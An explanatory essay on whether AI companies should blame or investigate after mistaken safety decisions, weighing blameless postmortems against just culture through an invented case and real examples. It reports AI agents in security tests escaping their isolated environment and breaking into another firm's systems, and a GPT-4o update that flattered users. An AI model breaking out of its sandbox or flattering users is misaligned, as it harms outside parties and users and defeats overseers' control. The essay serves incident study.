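# Blame or Investigation After a Mistaken Safety Decision in an AI Company

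## What an investigation needs from the people who made the decision

An organisation that discovers it made a mistaken safety decision usually wants to know who was at fault. It also wants to know why the people involved decided as they did, so that others do not repeat the mistake. These aims conflict because both depend on what the same few people are willing to say, and someone who expects to lose a job or face a lawsuit has good reason to say little. Aviation and medicine have dealt with this conflict for decades. AI companies have come to it recently, and they hold much of the information an outsider would need to examine their mistakes.

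A safety-relevant decision is a choice that changes the chance of serious harm. Releasing a product, waiving a test, or ignoring a warning can be one. An insider is someone who took part in or witnessed the decision and knows things about it that the records do not show.

### An invented case: the open network connection

Suppose an AI company is about to release a new model and wants to test how well it can break into computers. The company runs the model as a group of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The test environment should have no internet access, but one network connection is open. Over a weekend the agents find it, and by Monday morning they have reached another firm's server.

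Three people at the company contributed to this. An engineer noticed the open connection on Thursday and said nothing. A team lead had waived a check that would probably have caught it. An executive had set the team's deadline. The case is fictional, but similar things have happened. According to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agents in one of its security tests got past their controls in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

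### How a mistaken decision differs from a slip or a broken machine

If a faulty switch had opened the connection, investigators could take it apart, and its condition would explain most of what happened. A typing error is nearly as simple to explain. *Reducing number entry errors* gives the example of someone filling in an expense claim. Hitting the wrong key is a slip, picking up the wrong receipts and copying them perfectly is a mistake, and inflating the figures on purpose is a violation. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* defines slips, and lapses such as forgetting a step, as actions that depart from the plan, and mistakes as actions that follow an inadequate plan.

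People who make a mistaken decision do what they meant to do, so explaining the decision requires finding out why it seemed like a good idea at the time. The accident researcher Sidney Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, makes this the central question of any inquiry into what people did before an accident. He starts from what he calls local rationality, the principle that people do what seems reasonable given what they know, what they are trying to achieve, and how much time and attention they have.

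Investigators often stop before asking why a person acted as they did. They find the rule that someone broke, or the step that would have prevented the accident, and call it the cause. Dekker objects that this doesn't explain the person's action. Written procedures and actual work nearly always differ somewhere, even when nothing goes wrong, so a determined investigator can almost always find a broken rule. Hindsight bias (the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was) makes the missed step look more glaring. A company may correctly find that the team lead waived a required check and still not know what would stop the next team lead from doing the same.

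Whether to call a failure a "slip", a "mistake" or a "violation" depends on what the person was thinking. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* describes how the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sorts human failure into unintended errors and deliberate violations. The engineer who said nothing may have assumed that someone had opened the connection on purpose, which would be a mistake, or may have meant to mention it after a meeting and forgotten. If the engineer knew of a duty to report it and decided not to, the silence was a violation. In every case, the system log for Thursday afternoon would show the same thing, that one user opened the settings page and closed it again.

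### Blame, scapegoating and structured investigation

Blaming a person or an organisation means holding them at fault, with or without a formal penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes competing philosophical theories of blame as a judgement about someone, an emotion such as resentment, a change in how one intends to treat the person, or a form of protest. A manager can blame someone in any of these ways without dismissing anybody, and employees are likely to notice.

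Almost all of these theories set aside the purely causal sense of "blame", as in "a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour". That sense matters to investigators, who can conclude that the engineer's silence helped cause the incident without holding it against the engineer. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi makes a similar point about forgiveness, that someone who forgives a wrong still believes the other person did it.

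In practice, Chislenko argues in *Causal Blame*, people often cannot easily tell the two senses apart, and blaming a person tends to exaggerate that person's part in causing what happened. Scapegoating is the extreme form, in which a person is given more than their real share of the fault and other causes go unexamined. A scapegoat need not be innocent. The engineer saw the open connection and kept quiet, but the company would still be scapegoating the engineer if it treated that silence as the whole explanation.

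A structured investigation aims to explain an event and prevent its repetition, using a set method and rules of evidence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants AI companies to log cases of misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the most serious ones this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's central questions would be what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment conditions produced them. Because people chose those conditions, an investigation that begins with the agents will eventually have to examine someone's decision, which requires a different kind of evidence.

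### What records show and what only insiders can tell

AI companies keep unusually detailed records. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say that investigators of an agent incident would need activity logs, including the agent's instructions, written reasoning and timestamped actions. They would also need system documentation, including logs of changes between versions, and information about the agent's tools and any errors those tools produced. In serious cases, they would need access to the model itself so that they could rerun the incident.

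With all of this, investigators of the open connection could reconstruct the weekend almost minute by minute, including when the agents found the way out, what reasoning they wrote down before using it, and which commands they sent to the other firm's server. The company's ordinary paperwork would show some of what people did, including the name on the waiver, the message announcing the deadline and the engineer's visit to the settings page. Some of these records may be missing, since many developers keep logs only briefly because of storage costs or privacy rules, as Ezell and colleagues note.

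Their list consists of records and technical access, with no entry for interviews with the developer's staff. The omission is understandable in a framework for working out why an agent misbehaved. The framework borrows from methods that aviation uses to trace an accident from a pilot's error back through supervision to the way the organisation works. In the AI version, the agent makes the errors of understanding and decision-making. The developer's design choices appear among the causes, but little on the list would help an investigator learn why the developer's staff made them.

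Insiders have that knowledge. They can say which options they weighed, which doubts they kept to themselves and what they thought their managers wanted. A careful company might have some of this in its meeting notes, but most of it is never written down. According to Dekker, this is because complex work usually has several goals, such as safety and punctuality, and organisations mostly do not specify in writing which takes priority when they conflict. Employees work that out from experience. A pilot who takes off in bad weather may be responding to how the airline reacted the last time a flight was late, something the airline's manuals won't include.

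Even a word-for-word recording can fail to show why people made a decision. In 1995 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after its crew had accepted a late change of runway. The investigators had the cockpit recording, in which the captain and first officer agreed to the change within four seconds, and they attributed the crew's errors to haste. Dekker objects that they pieced this "hurry" together from remarks made over more than half an hour, each in its own context. The investigators had some basis for their explanation, because the captain had earlier said that he wanted to speed up the arrival. But the recording alone does not show how much the flight's delay influenced the two pilots in those four seconds.

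Testimony can also be wrong, because people forget things and make their own part in a story look better. A team lead who remembers no pressure about the deadline may have complained about it in a message that is still on file. In Dekker's method, investigators first build a timeline from the record and only later ask what people were trying to do and what they were paying attention to, so that they can check an insider's account against the timeline. Investigators also need the records to know what to ask.

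Investigators sometimes have to work without testimony. Dekker recounts the 1994 crash of a military helicopter in Scotland, which killed all 29 people on board. An official finding held the pilots guilty of gross negligence, though they could not give their account. Citing a newspaper report, he adds that nobody seriously examined possible faults in the aircraft, despite 160 reported cases of helicopter controls moving without a pilot's command. At the AI company, the people who made the decision are alive and available, but investigators can still end up with as little information.

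### What each silence would cost

If the engineer says nothing, the company knows only that someone saw the setting and did not report it, which isn't enough to tell what to fix. If the engineer thought the open connection was deliberate, the settings page needed clearer labels. If the engineer had reported similar problems twice before and never got a reply, the team needed a manager who answers. If the engineer was afraid of being the person who held up the release, neither change would help.

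The team lead's silence could be more dangerous. The records contain a waiver, a name and perhaps a stock phrase such as "low risk". The lead might have explained that the check takes two days, that it had produced only false alarms for a year, and that every team lead in the company now waives it. If so, other tests are running without the check now. That would be the most urgent fact in the case, and an investigator who looked only at the paperwork for one weekend could easily miss it.

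Investigators can easily leave out the executive, who is furthest from the event. The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, uses the term "latent conditions" for weaknesses that designers, procedure writers and senior managers build into a system through their decisions. Time pressure is one of his examples. Such a condition can lie dormant for years until it combines with somebody's error. Reason adds that the decision behind it need not have been a mistake, and the deadline may well have been sensible. Only the executive can say whether the date was fixed or merely hoped for, and what would have happened if someone had asked for another week. The engineer and the team lead acted on guesses about both. If the executive would gladly have moved the date but they were both sure of the opposite, that misunderstanding is a large part of the explanation, and investigators will discover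 it only if all three talk.

Suppose the company dismisses the engineer on the first day. It can announce that it has acted, but it still does not know who opened the connection, since the engineer only noticed it. It also does not know why the team lead waived the check or whether other tests have the same flaw. The engineer, who may now be talking to a lawyer, has little reason to help, and the team lead and the executive may say less for fear of being dismissed too.

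Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* describes an early dismissal of this kind. In 1796, the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant Kinnebrook because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the case and found that the imprecision had systematic causes, which replacing Kinnebrook could not have fixed.

### The trade-off and four views on it

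In its simplest form the trade-off is this. The company needs the engineer's account in order to learn why the incident happened, and that same account may be the best evidence for punishing the engineer. If the company uses what people tell it to punish them, it gives them a reason to keep quiet. If it promises not to, it may have to leave someone in place who acted recklessly, and the people at the firm whose server the agents reached may feel that nobody has answered for it. How strongly employees respond to either policy is a question of fact, and people who agree on the trade-off still disagree about what a company should do. There are four main views:

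- The company should investigate without blame, through a blameless postmortem, which is a written review that looks for causes and by rule faults no individual.
- It should adopt a just culture, a rule under which honest error goes unpunished while gross negligence and wilful violation do not.
- It should hold the people who made the decision responsible for it, the executive as much as the engineer.
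- It should separate the safety inquiry from punishment, so that one body takes statements for the sole purpose of prevention and another decides about fault without using them.

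## The case for investigating without blame

Just after the Second World War, the researcher Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones studied why pilots kept making the same errors in the cockpit. Pilots confused the flap handle with the landing gear handle because the two usually looked and felt alike and were close together. Replacing the pilots would not have changed the handles. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker traces what he calls the "new view" of human error to this work. In this view, an error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system and the starting point for an inquiry, whereas in the "old view" the error is the cause of the accident and the inquiry can stop there.

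Software companies later took up the idea. In *Learning from Failure at Etsy* (2012), the engineer John Allspaw explained how Etsy, an online marketplace, reviewed failures of its website without punishing the people involved. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the handbook by the site reliability engineers who keep Google's services running, describes a similar practice.

### Why the conditions outlast the person

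The arguments for investigating without blame all start from the principle of local rationality, which holds that people do what makes sense to them given what they know at the time. Dekker applies it to the crash of ValuJet flight 592, which killed 110 people after oxygen generators caught fire in the cargo hold. Employees of a maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had loaded the generators without safety caps, and prosecutors brought charges. The editor of an aviation magazine approved of the charges, arguing that people need some fear of prosecution to do their jobs correctly.

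Dekker, drawing on the writer William Langewiesche, describes the job as the mechanics saw it. Their work card required them to cap any generator that was not "expended". The ones they were removing were "expired", which meant something different, and many of the mechanics were Spanish speakers working from English instructions. There were also no caps available in Miami. These details don't prove that the mechanics did their job well, but they show what needed fixing, which we couldn't learn just from knowing that the mechanics left the caps off.

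Dekker calls the opposing belief the "bad apple theory": a system is safe apart from a few unreliable people, so removing them makes it safe again. In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, he tests the theory on a private jet that pitched violently during its descent, killing seven passengers who were not strapped in. Prosecutors charged the pilots, who had ignored a warning light. Dekker found that the light had been on for four months and that pilots had no checklist for responding to it. They should have slowed the aircraft to below 260 knots, but that procedure wasn't in any manual. If the operator had only dismissed the two pilots, their replacements would have had the same warning light and still no procedure for it.

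The argument is strongest where most people would have done the same thing. It is weaker where one person is unusually careless, since a replacement would probably take more care. Dekker answers that investigators are bad at telling who was unusually careless. After a fatal crash, a pilot's colleagues may well say they always knew he would crash. Dekker distrusts such remarks because people who know the outcome look for flaws that fit it. His warning about hindsight is fair, but it doesn't apply when colleagues had complained about an employee before anything went wrong.

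Dekker also doesn't want investigators to move the blame up to managers. He criticises a system for classifying aviation errors that lists supervisors' failings, such as not providing training, because investigators who use it judge supervisors without explaining why they acted as they did. In the invented case of the open network connection, he would object to the finding "the executive set a reckless deadline" for the same reason he would object to "the engineer was careless".

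### Why fear costs the company information

Allspaw wants engineers to describe what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they had assumed, and in what order they thought things were happening. Logs rarely show expectations or assumptions, and a frightened engineer can withhold them without lying.

He describes a cycle that starts when a company punishes an engineer. Other engineers start to keep details to themselves, so managers know less about how people really work. Weaknesses then stay hidden and cause more failures, and managers punish more people for those failures.

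Dekker goes further and calls punishing and learning "mutually exclusive". He supports this with a series of contrasts, for example that punishment treats the culprit as a special case while learning treats the failure as part of the system. These contrasts describe two attitudes well, but they don't show that an organisation can't do both. Allspaw's more modest claim that people who fear punishment tell less is enough to support blameless review, though how much less they tell has to be measured.

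Allspaw says his method still holds engineers accountable. Etsy expected them to explain their errors in detail and help design the fix, since they knew more about the error than anyone else. He reports that engineers who felt safe were keen to do this.

### A blameless postmortem, step by step

Before anything goes wrong, the company decides which events will require a review. Google's usual triggers include any loss of data, a disruption to users above a set threshold, and a failure that its monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in an event can also request a review. Fixed triggers make reviews routine, so being asked to take part is less likely to look like an accusation. The invented AI company might list "an agent reached a system outside its test environment" and "a team waived a required check". The second trigger would have led to a review of the team lead's waiver even if the agents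 had never found the open connection.

Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes meetings in which the people involved in an incident build a timeline together. At the AI company, the timeline would start well before the weekend, with the deadline and the waiver. The entry for Thursday might read, "An engineer saw the open connection and took it to be deliberate, because the previous test had needed one." A personnel manager should probably not take part. In his notes on a later edition of the *Field Guide*, Neward quotes Dekker's warning that an investigation can quickly turn into a performance review when the HR department is involved.

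The speed of a review matters too. The *Postmortem Culture* chapter in a later workbook by Google's engineers contrasts a review that staff circulated within a week with one that took four months, by which time people tend to forget key details.

The participants then look for the conditions that contributed to the incident. Google and Dekker differ a little about causes. Google's reviewers ask whether a draft has gone deep enough into the "root cause", while Dekker thinks that no accident has a single cause and that investigators choose where to stop looking. Both would look beyond "the engineer failed to report it" and ask why the settings page didn't show whether a connection was intentional, why the waived check took two days, and why nobody thought they could ask for more time.

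Writing up an incident without blame takes some care, because the document has to describe what people did. Google's workbook includes a deliberately bad example that holds one named employee solely responsible and uses the phrase "careless ignorance". It also describes a hypothetical vice-president who insists that someone must have known the plan was a bad idea and asks why nobody listened to that person. To examine missed warnings without searching for an individual, the workbook suggests asking instead whether there were warning signs and why "we" might have dismissed them.

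In the invented case, "the team lead recklessly waived the check" would become "the team lead waived the check, which had produced only false alarms for a year and would have taken two days". This wording removes the accusation, but colleagues will still know who the team lead is.

At Google, senior engineers check the draft review. They ask, among other things, whether the team has preserved the important data, described the full impact and proposed suitable actions. The company then shares the review as widely as it can.

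Each action needs one owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can verify. Google's bad example includes a proposal to make humans "less error-prone", which nobody could ever mark as done. For the open connection, the list might begin like this:

- By Friday, the head of testing finds every other test that is running without the waived check.
- By the end of the month, the infrastructure lead makes it impossible to start an isolated test while an outside connection is open.
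- Before the next release, the executive tells every team who can move a deadline and how to ask.

### OpenAI's review of the sycophantic update

Etsy and Google developed these reviews largely for outages. In May 2025 OpenAI published something closer to a review of a decision. On 24 and 25 April it had released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin".

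OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave the fuller account. Before the release, some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no pre-release evaluation for it. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update and now says that "this was the wrong call".

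This explains the decision quite well, because a reader can see both why someone would trust two sets of measurements over a vague unease and why those measurements were poor. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's trials with users also rely partly on those ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well in them. The good trial result was therefore weaker evidence than it looked.

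OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics look good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy. Willison was pleased with OpenAI's second account and compared it to a good postmortem of an outage.

In its account, OpenAI writes "we decided to launch" but doesn't identify who approved the release, even by role. It also doesn't say how many testers were uneasy, whether any of them argued for a delay, or whether the team was under time pressure. The promised improvements have no named owners and no deadlines.

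The company may have recorded all this internally. But a blameless review can include it too, by describing what the person who approved the release knew and expected without naming or faulting anyone. Leaving it out makes the account less useful. If the testers' doubts never reached the person who decided, OpenAI needed a better way to pass them on. If that person heard the doubts and discounted them, OpenAI needed a different rule for weighing evidence, which is the fix it chose. Some critics would add that a corporate "we" mainly protects executives.

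### Anthropic's response to the Claude Code leak

OpenAI's account does not mention discipline. Boris Cherny, who created the programming tool Claude Code at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, addressed the subject in 2026, after Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of the tool's source code. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* quotes him as writing that it is "never an individual's fault". He blamed "the process, the culture, or the infra", and said that the team had already improved its automation. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* quotes further posts, in which he wrote that the team had done one of several manual steps incorrectly, that "no one was fired", and that it was "an honest mistake".

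Cherny, who had first-hand knowledge, posted that the company didn't dismiss anyone, though the posts don't rule out milder penalties. One outside expert told Fortune (2026) that someone appeared to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this.

By Cherny's account, this was a slip, and slips are the easiest errors to forgive. The GPT-4o release is a harder test of blameless investigation because people at OpenAI weighed evidence and chose to release the model. Cherny's two remarks also aren't quite consistent. If no individual is ever at fault, it shouldn't matter whether the mistake was honest. By mentioning honesty, he suggested that Anthropic might have treated a dishonest mistake differently.

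### Whether reviews become a ritual

A company can hold blameless reviews for years without becoming safer. *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill*, an engineer's article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes the typical meeting. A group gathers for an hour a few days after the incident. Someone may remind everyone that they are blameless, and whether they believe it may depend on who is in the room. With ten minutes left, they list fixes, including some that would be laughable in any other setting. They then set the list aside for other work. In an industry survey that the article cites, 91 percent of respondents considered collecting such fixes the core purpose of the reviews.

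Repeated incidents give the objection some force. According to Axios, as quoted in SUCCESS's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Road Map*, the 2026 leak was the second time in just over a year that Claude Code had exposed its source this way. Whatever Anthropic did after the first leak did not prevent the second.

Google's workbook also describes a repeated incident. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers and reran an automated process that had partly failed. On the second run the list of machines to retire was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as an instruction to retire every machine of that type. Within minutes it had erased those machines' disks worldwide. Few users noticed, because Google had enough spare capacity elsewhere. Three years later a similar incident took a number of these machines out of service. Google reports that the fixes from the first review made the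 second incident much smaller and slower to spread. The review was useful because it reduced the damage, but it did not prevent a recurrence, which is what companies usually promise after an incident.

Defenders of blameless reviews accept that the reviews can become less effective over time, and suggest remedies. Google advises managers to reward engineers for completing fixes as well as for writing reviews, and for two weeks a year its staff compete to close old action items. When a failure recurs, Google recommends asking whether new features are taking priority over repairs. A company racing to release its next model may find that question hard to answer honestly.

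*Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill* argues that reviews are most valuable for correcting engineers' understanding of how their company's systems and teams fit together, more than for the list of fixes. Its author spent three months observing twelve engineers at one company and found that they used past reviews this way. One review revealed that a customer support team in another state was handling many security problems and had no way to contact the security engineers. The company connected the two groups and began training the support staff, changes that a fix for the single incident would probably not have included.

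Dekker distrusts long lists of fixes. He writes that after each incident, organisations add rules aimed at that incident, and the rules match real work less and less. An airline vice-president told him about senior captains who had grown so tired of new procedures that they stopped updating their manuals, and who all survived to retirement.

These replies show that reviews can be worthwhile, but they are weak evidence of what reviews usually achieve. The three-month study covered one company, which the researcher chose for its high performance. Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages, but neither chapter includes figures that would let a reader check this.

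### Whether the method can handle bad faith

According to Google's handbook, the writers of a postmortem should assume that everyone involved had good intentions. Local rationality, as Allspaw explains it, means that a person would not have taken an action unless it made sense to them at the time. This does not justify assuming good intentions, because a saboteur's actions also make sense given what the saboteur wants.

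In 2024 a programmer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had planted it after spending more than two years gaining the project's trust. If Jia Tan had joined a blameless review and convincingly described the backdoor as an innocent mistake, that account would have been part of the attack. Employees without hostile aims can also mislead a review. Someone who routinely takes risks for convenience doesn't want an accident, but has a strong reason to deceive colleagues about how it happened.

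Dekker replies that people see villains too readily. He quotes a book that describes "rogue pilots" as a silent menace in the cockpits of airlines and military jets, and he treats this idea as another version of the bad apple theory. Most people don't come to work to do a bad job, so a company that designs its inquiries to find saboteurs will frighten many honest employees to catch very few saboteurs. Allspaw allows more for the possibility of misconduct. Etsy did distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and it relied on the engineers who did the work to say where the line was.

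A blameless review can also find evidence of sabotage, because investigators compare each person's account with the logs. Some of its questions are useful even when the culprit is known. After the XZ attack, it was still worth asking how one little-known contributor could gain so much control over software that so many people depended on.

The defenders don't settle how a review should end if it finds that someone acted in bad faith. Suppose that on the fourth day, the invented company finds in its logs that the engineer opened the connection on purpose and sent the details to someone outside. The company would have to stop treating the engineer as a colleague who made an error, and call in its security staff or the police. It would also have to decide whether to let them use what the engineer said during the first three days, when it had promised that nobody would be punished. If it hands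 those statements over, the next engineer has a reason to doubt the promise.

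## The case for punishing recklessness but not honest error

A company can avoid part of this dilemma by telling its employees in advance what it will punish. Engineers then know they can safely describe an honest error, and the company can punish someone who opened the connection on purpose without breaking a promise. Safety specialists call this approach a just culture. James Reason, the psychologist who wrote about latent conditions, described it in a 1997 book on accidents in organisations. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aviation safety, wrote an influential guide to it for hospitals in 2001.

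### Why Reason and Marx reject both extremes

James Reason objects to a blanket amnesty in his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). He thinks the "no-blame" movement of the 1990s improved on what came before, because most unsafe acts are honest errors and punishing them prevents very little. But he says it doesn't deal with people who wilfully, and often repeatedly, do dangerous things, and it offers no way to tell a culpable act from a blameless one. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* adds that employees wouldn't find a blanket amnesty credible.

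Reason also writes that aviation organisations that have tried to separate culpable acts from honest errors seem to put only about 10 percent of the actions behind bad events in the first group. He cites no study for this figure. If it is roughly right, a company could promise not to punish most of the people involved in an incident and still punish the rest.

Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, argues against punishing everyone, because punishment can deter a person who chooses to take a risk but has little effect on someone who doesn't intend to make a mistake. He quotes a US airline's policy under which an employee who made an error of judgement, and told a manager within ten minutes, still lost five days' pay. A second mishap meant dismissal. The airline also threatened to dismiss anyone who failed to report, but an employee who thought nobody had noticed the error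 would be tempted to stay silent.

Marx adds that every organisation he knows of would discipline someone for recklessness, even those that call themselves "blame-free". If he is right, companies that hold blameless reviews would also punish some conduct, and their employees have to guess what.

The European Union has written just culture into law for civil aviation. Article 2(12) of *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines it as a culture in which front-line staff and others are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but in which "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts" are not tolerated. Because the standard depends on training and experience, a chief engineer might be at fault for a decision that would be excusable in a newly qualified mechanic.

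Ordinary negligence is the hardest conduct to place between honest error and recklessness. As Marx uses the terms, a negligent person should have noticed a risk but didn't, while a reckless person noticed a serious risk and took it anyway without good reason. A doctor who writes 100 mg instead of 10 mg is negligent. Marx found that most companies allowed punishment for negligence, but he wanted them to reserve it for recklessness. He quotes an opposing argument from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers who draft model laws. The institute argues that people who know they can be punished for carelessness have an extra reason to stop and think, so the threat may lead them to notice risks they would otherwise have missed.

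Marx replies that a company gains more by hearing the doctor's account. He points to large falls in accidents in aviation and other industries that made it safe to report errors, but he gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of leniency from the effects of other changes those industries made.

### Reason's decision tree

To decide whether an unsafe act was culpable, Reason proposed a series of questions. Investigators ask them separately about each act that contributed to an accident, beginning with the most serious possibility:

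1. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? If so, it may be sabotage, which is usually a matter for the police.
2. Had the person taken an unauthorised drug or alcohol? Reason treats this more leniently if there was a medical reason.
3. Did the person knowingly violate safe operating procedures? If so, investigators ask whether the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. Someone who broke a good procedure may have been reckless. If the procedure was bad, Reason calls the act a "system-induced violation".
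4. Could someone else with the same motivation, competence and qualifications have made the same error in the same circumstances? This is the substitution test. If the answer is no, investigators check whether the person lacked training or experience before they consider calling the error negligent.
5. Has the person committed unsafe acts before? Reason still regards the error as blameless if so, but suggests training or counselling.

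The guide suggests applying the substitution test by asking people who do the same job whether they would have behaved any differently, given how events unfolded and how things looked at the time. If they say "probably not", blame is inappropriate.

Reason later added a foresight test with Alan Hobbs. Investigators ask whether the person knowingly did something that an average worker would recognise as making a dangerous error more likely, such as working a double shift and becoming exhausted. If so, they still apply the substitution test before blaming anyone.

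### Marx's categories

In 2001 Marx sorted blameworthy conduct into four categories: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violations. One act can fall into several of them. By 2007, in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, an interview on a US government patient safety website, he was using three categories, each with its own response.

Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing. Managers should respond by improving the system. At-risk behaviour means taking a shortcut that the person has come to see as acceptable, such as a nurse not checking a patient's identity because she knows the patient. Managers should coach the person and look at why the shortcut is tempting. Reckless behaviour means choosing to endanger others, as a drunk driver does, and Marx thinks punishment is appropriate.

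The change matters because it removes rule-breaking as a separate category. Marx had already argued in 2001 that breaking a rule is a poor guide to fault. Sometimes a doctor has to break a rule to save a patient. One US airline found that over half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, mostly because employees had developed habits without realising how much risk they added. Read literally, the EU's phrase "wilful violations" could cover all of those employees. The regulation's detailed exceptions are narrower. According to *European Union Regulations*, Article 16(10) removes protection for wilful misconduct, or for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

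One of Marx's hospital examples shows the difference between breaking a rule and being reckless. A new staff member took blood from a patient who was annoyed by the bright lights. The hospital required her to label the tubes at the bedside, but she took them to the nurses' station so that the patient could have the lights off sooner. A nurse had put down another unlabelled tube there, and the new staff member mistook it for one of hers and labelled it with her patient's name. The patient later received the wrong blood and had a fairly severe reaction. Marx counts this as a knowing violation but not recklessness, because she saw no significant risk in walking to the nurses' station.

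In the other case, a laboratory technologist was supposed to have a second person check a unit of blood. The only person available was a supervisor she disliked, so she skipped the check and forged an absent colleague's initials. The blood was correct and the patient was fine. Marx considers the technologist much more culpable, although only the woman in the first case hurt anyone.

### The engineer, the team lead and the executive

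In the hypothetical case of the open network connection, the engineer is easy to judge if they assumed someone had opened it on purpose. Colleagues would probably say they might have assumed the same, particularly if an earlier test had needed a connection. Reason would call this a blameless error, and Marx would call it human error.

If the engineer knew of a duty to report the connection and kept quiet to avoid delaying the release, the answer is less clear. Investigators using Reason's tree would ask whether the reporting procedure was workable. An engineer who had reported similar problems twice and never got a reply could say that it wasn't. Investigators using Marx's categories would need to know how dangerous the engineer thought the open connection was. They have only the engineer's word for that, and an engineer who has read the company's policy knows that admitting to having seen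 a serious danger makes punishment more likely.

Marx recognises this difficulty and asks whether the woman who labelled the tubes would have told the same story if she had expected punishment for breaking a rule. She might have said that she had followed the procedure and didn't know how the mistake happened. His solution is to punish fewer things, so that fewer people have a reason to lie. This helps the woman, but people whose behaviour is close to the line between at-risk and reckless still have a strong reason to play down what they knew.

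The team lead knowingly waived a required check. If the company allowed team leads to grant waivers, the lead broke no rule. If it didn't, investigators would again ask whether the procedure was workable. The lead could have completed the two-day check by missing the deadline. Under the network's guide, investigators should also consider whether a violation had become part of "local working practices", and this one had, since every team lead waived the check.

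In Reason's original tree, the substitution test applies only to people who did not knowingly break a procedure. The team lead's best defence is that any other lead would have done the same, but investigators following the tree would consider it only indirectly. With the later foresight test, they would ask the lead's peers whether they would have done the same.

Marx would probably call the waiver at-risk behaviour, so the company should coach the lead and redesign the check. His answer would change if the lead had waived the check knowing that these agents were unusually good at finding open connections. It would also change if the lead had recorded the check as complete, which would be much like forging the initials.

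The executive comes out best. Setting a deadline broke no procedure, and nobody intended harm. The executive also passes the substitution test, because many of their peers, the people who run AI companies, would have set a similar date. But it is hard to tell whether they would have done so because the deadline was reasonable or because the whole industry is in a hurry.

Under Marx's categories, the result depends on what the executive knew. An executive who had heard that the tests needed another week and refused to allow it might be reckless, while one who had never heard this would at most be negligent. This gives an odd advantage to managers whose staff are afraid to bring them bad news, because managers can't consciously disregard a risk they don't know about.

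In a 2004 version of the tree, which the network's guide reproduces, the psychologist Patrick Hudson tried to correct the focus on junior staff. For each type of violation, he adds questions about supervisors and managers. When employees routinely break a rule, he recommends coaching people at all levels for having condoned it. Under this version, the executive might bear some responsibility, but only if managers could have known that team leads were skipping the check.

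A company can also choose a policy that treats the engineer most harshly. Marx praises an international airline's policy of not blaming employees who report a mishap, except in cases of deliberate harm, recklessness or failure to report a safety problem. If the AI company adopted that policy, the engineer could be the only one of the three to face discipline. The airline has a good reason to punish failure to report, since it depends on these reports, but an engineer who kept quiet out of fear would then also be afraid of being disciplined for keeping quiet.

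### Whether people can judge a decision fairly once they know the outcome

All these tests require investigators to work out how a decision looked before anyone knew the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how well people can do this in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003).

In Fischhoff's main experiment, 367 students in Israel read short descriptions of events that they knew little about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some students nothing about what had happened, and told each of the other groups that a different outcome was the true one. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

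Students who had heard that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than students who hadn't in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Among English-speaking students, for instance, those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, and those who thought the British had won gave it 57 percent. The reported outcome also affected which facts students considered relevant. One sentence said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won considered this much more relevant than did students who thought the Gurkhas had won.

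Fischhoff acknowledges that some of this shift could be reasonable, because an outcome can teach us about the situation that produced it. He therefore ran two more experiments in which the outcome should have made no difference. In one, he told 80 students the outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher on average than students who didn't know it. In the other, with 94 students, those who knew an outcome had to guess the answers of students who didn't, and the difference was 8.7 points.

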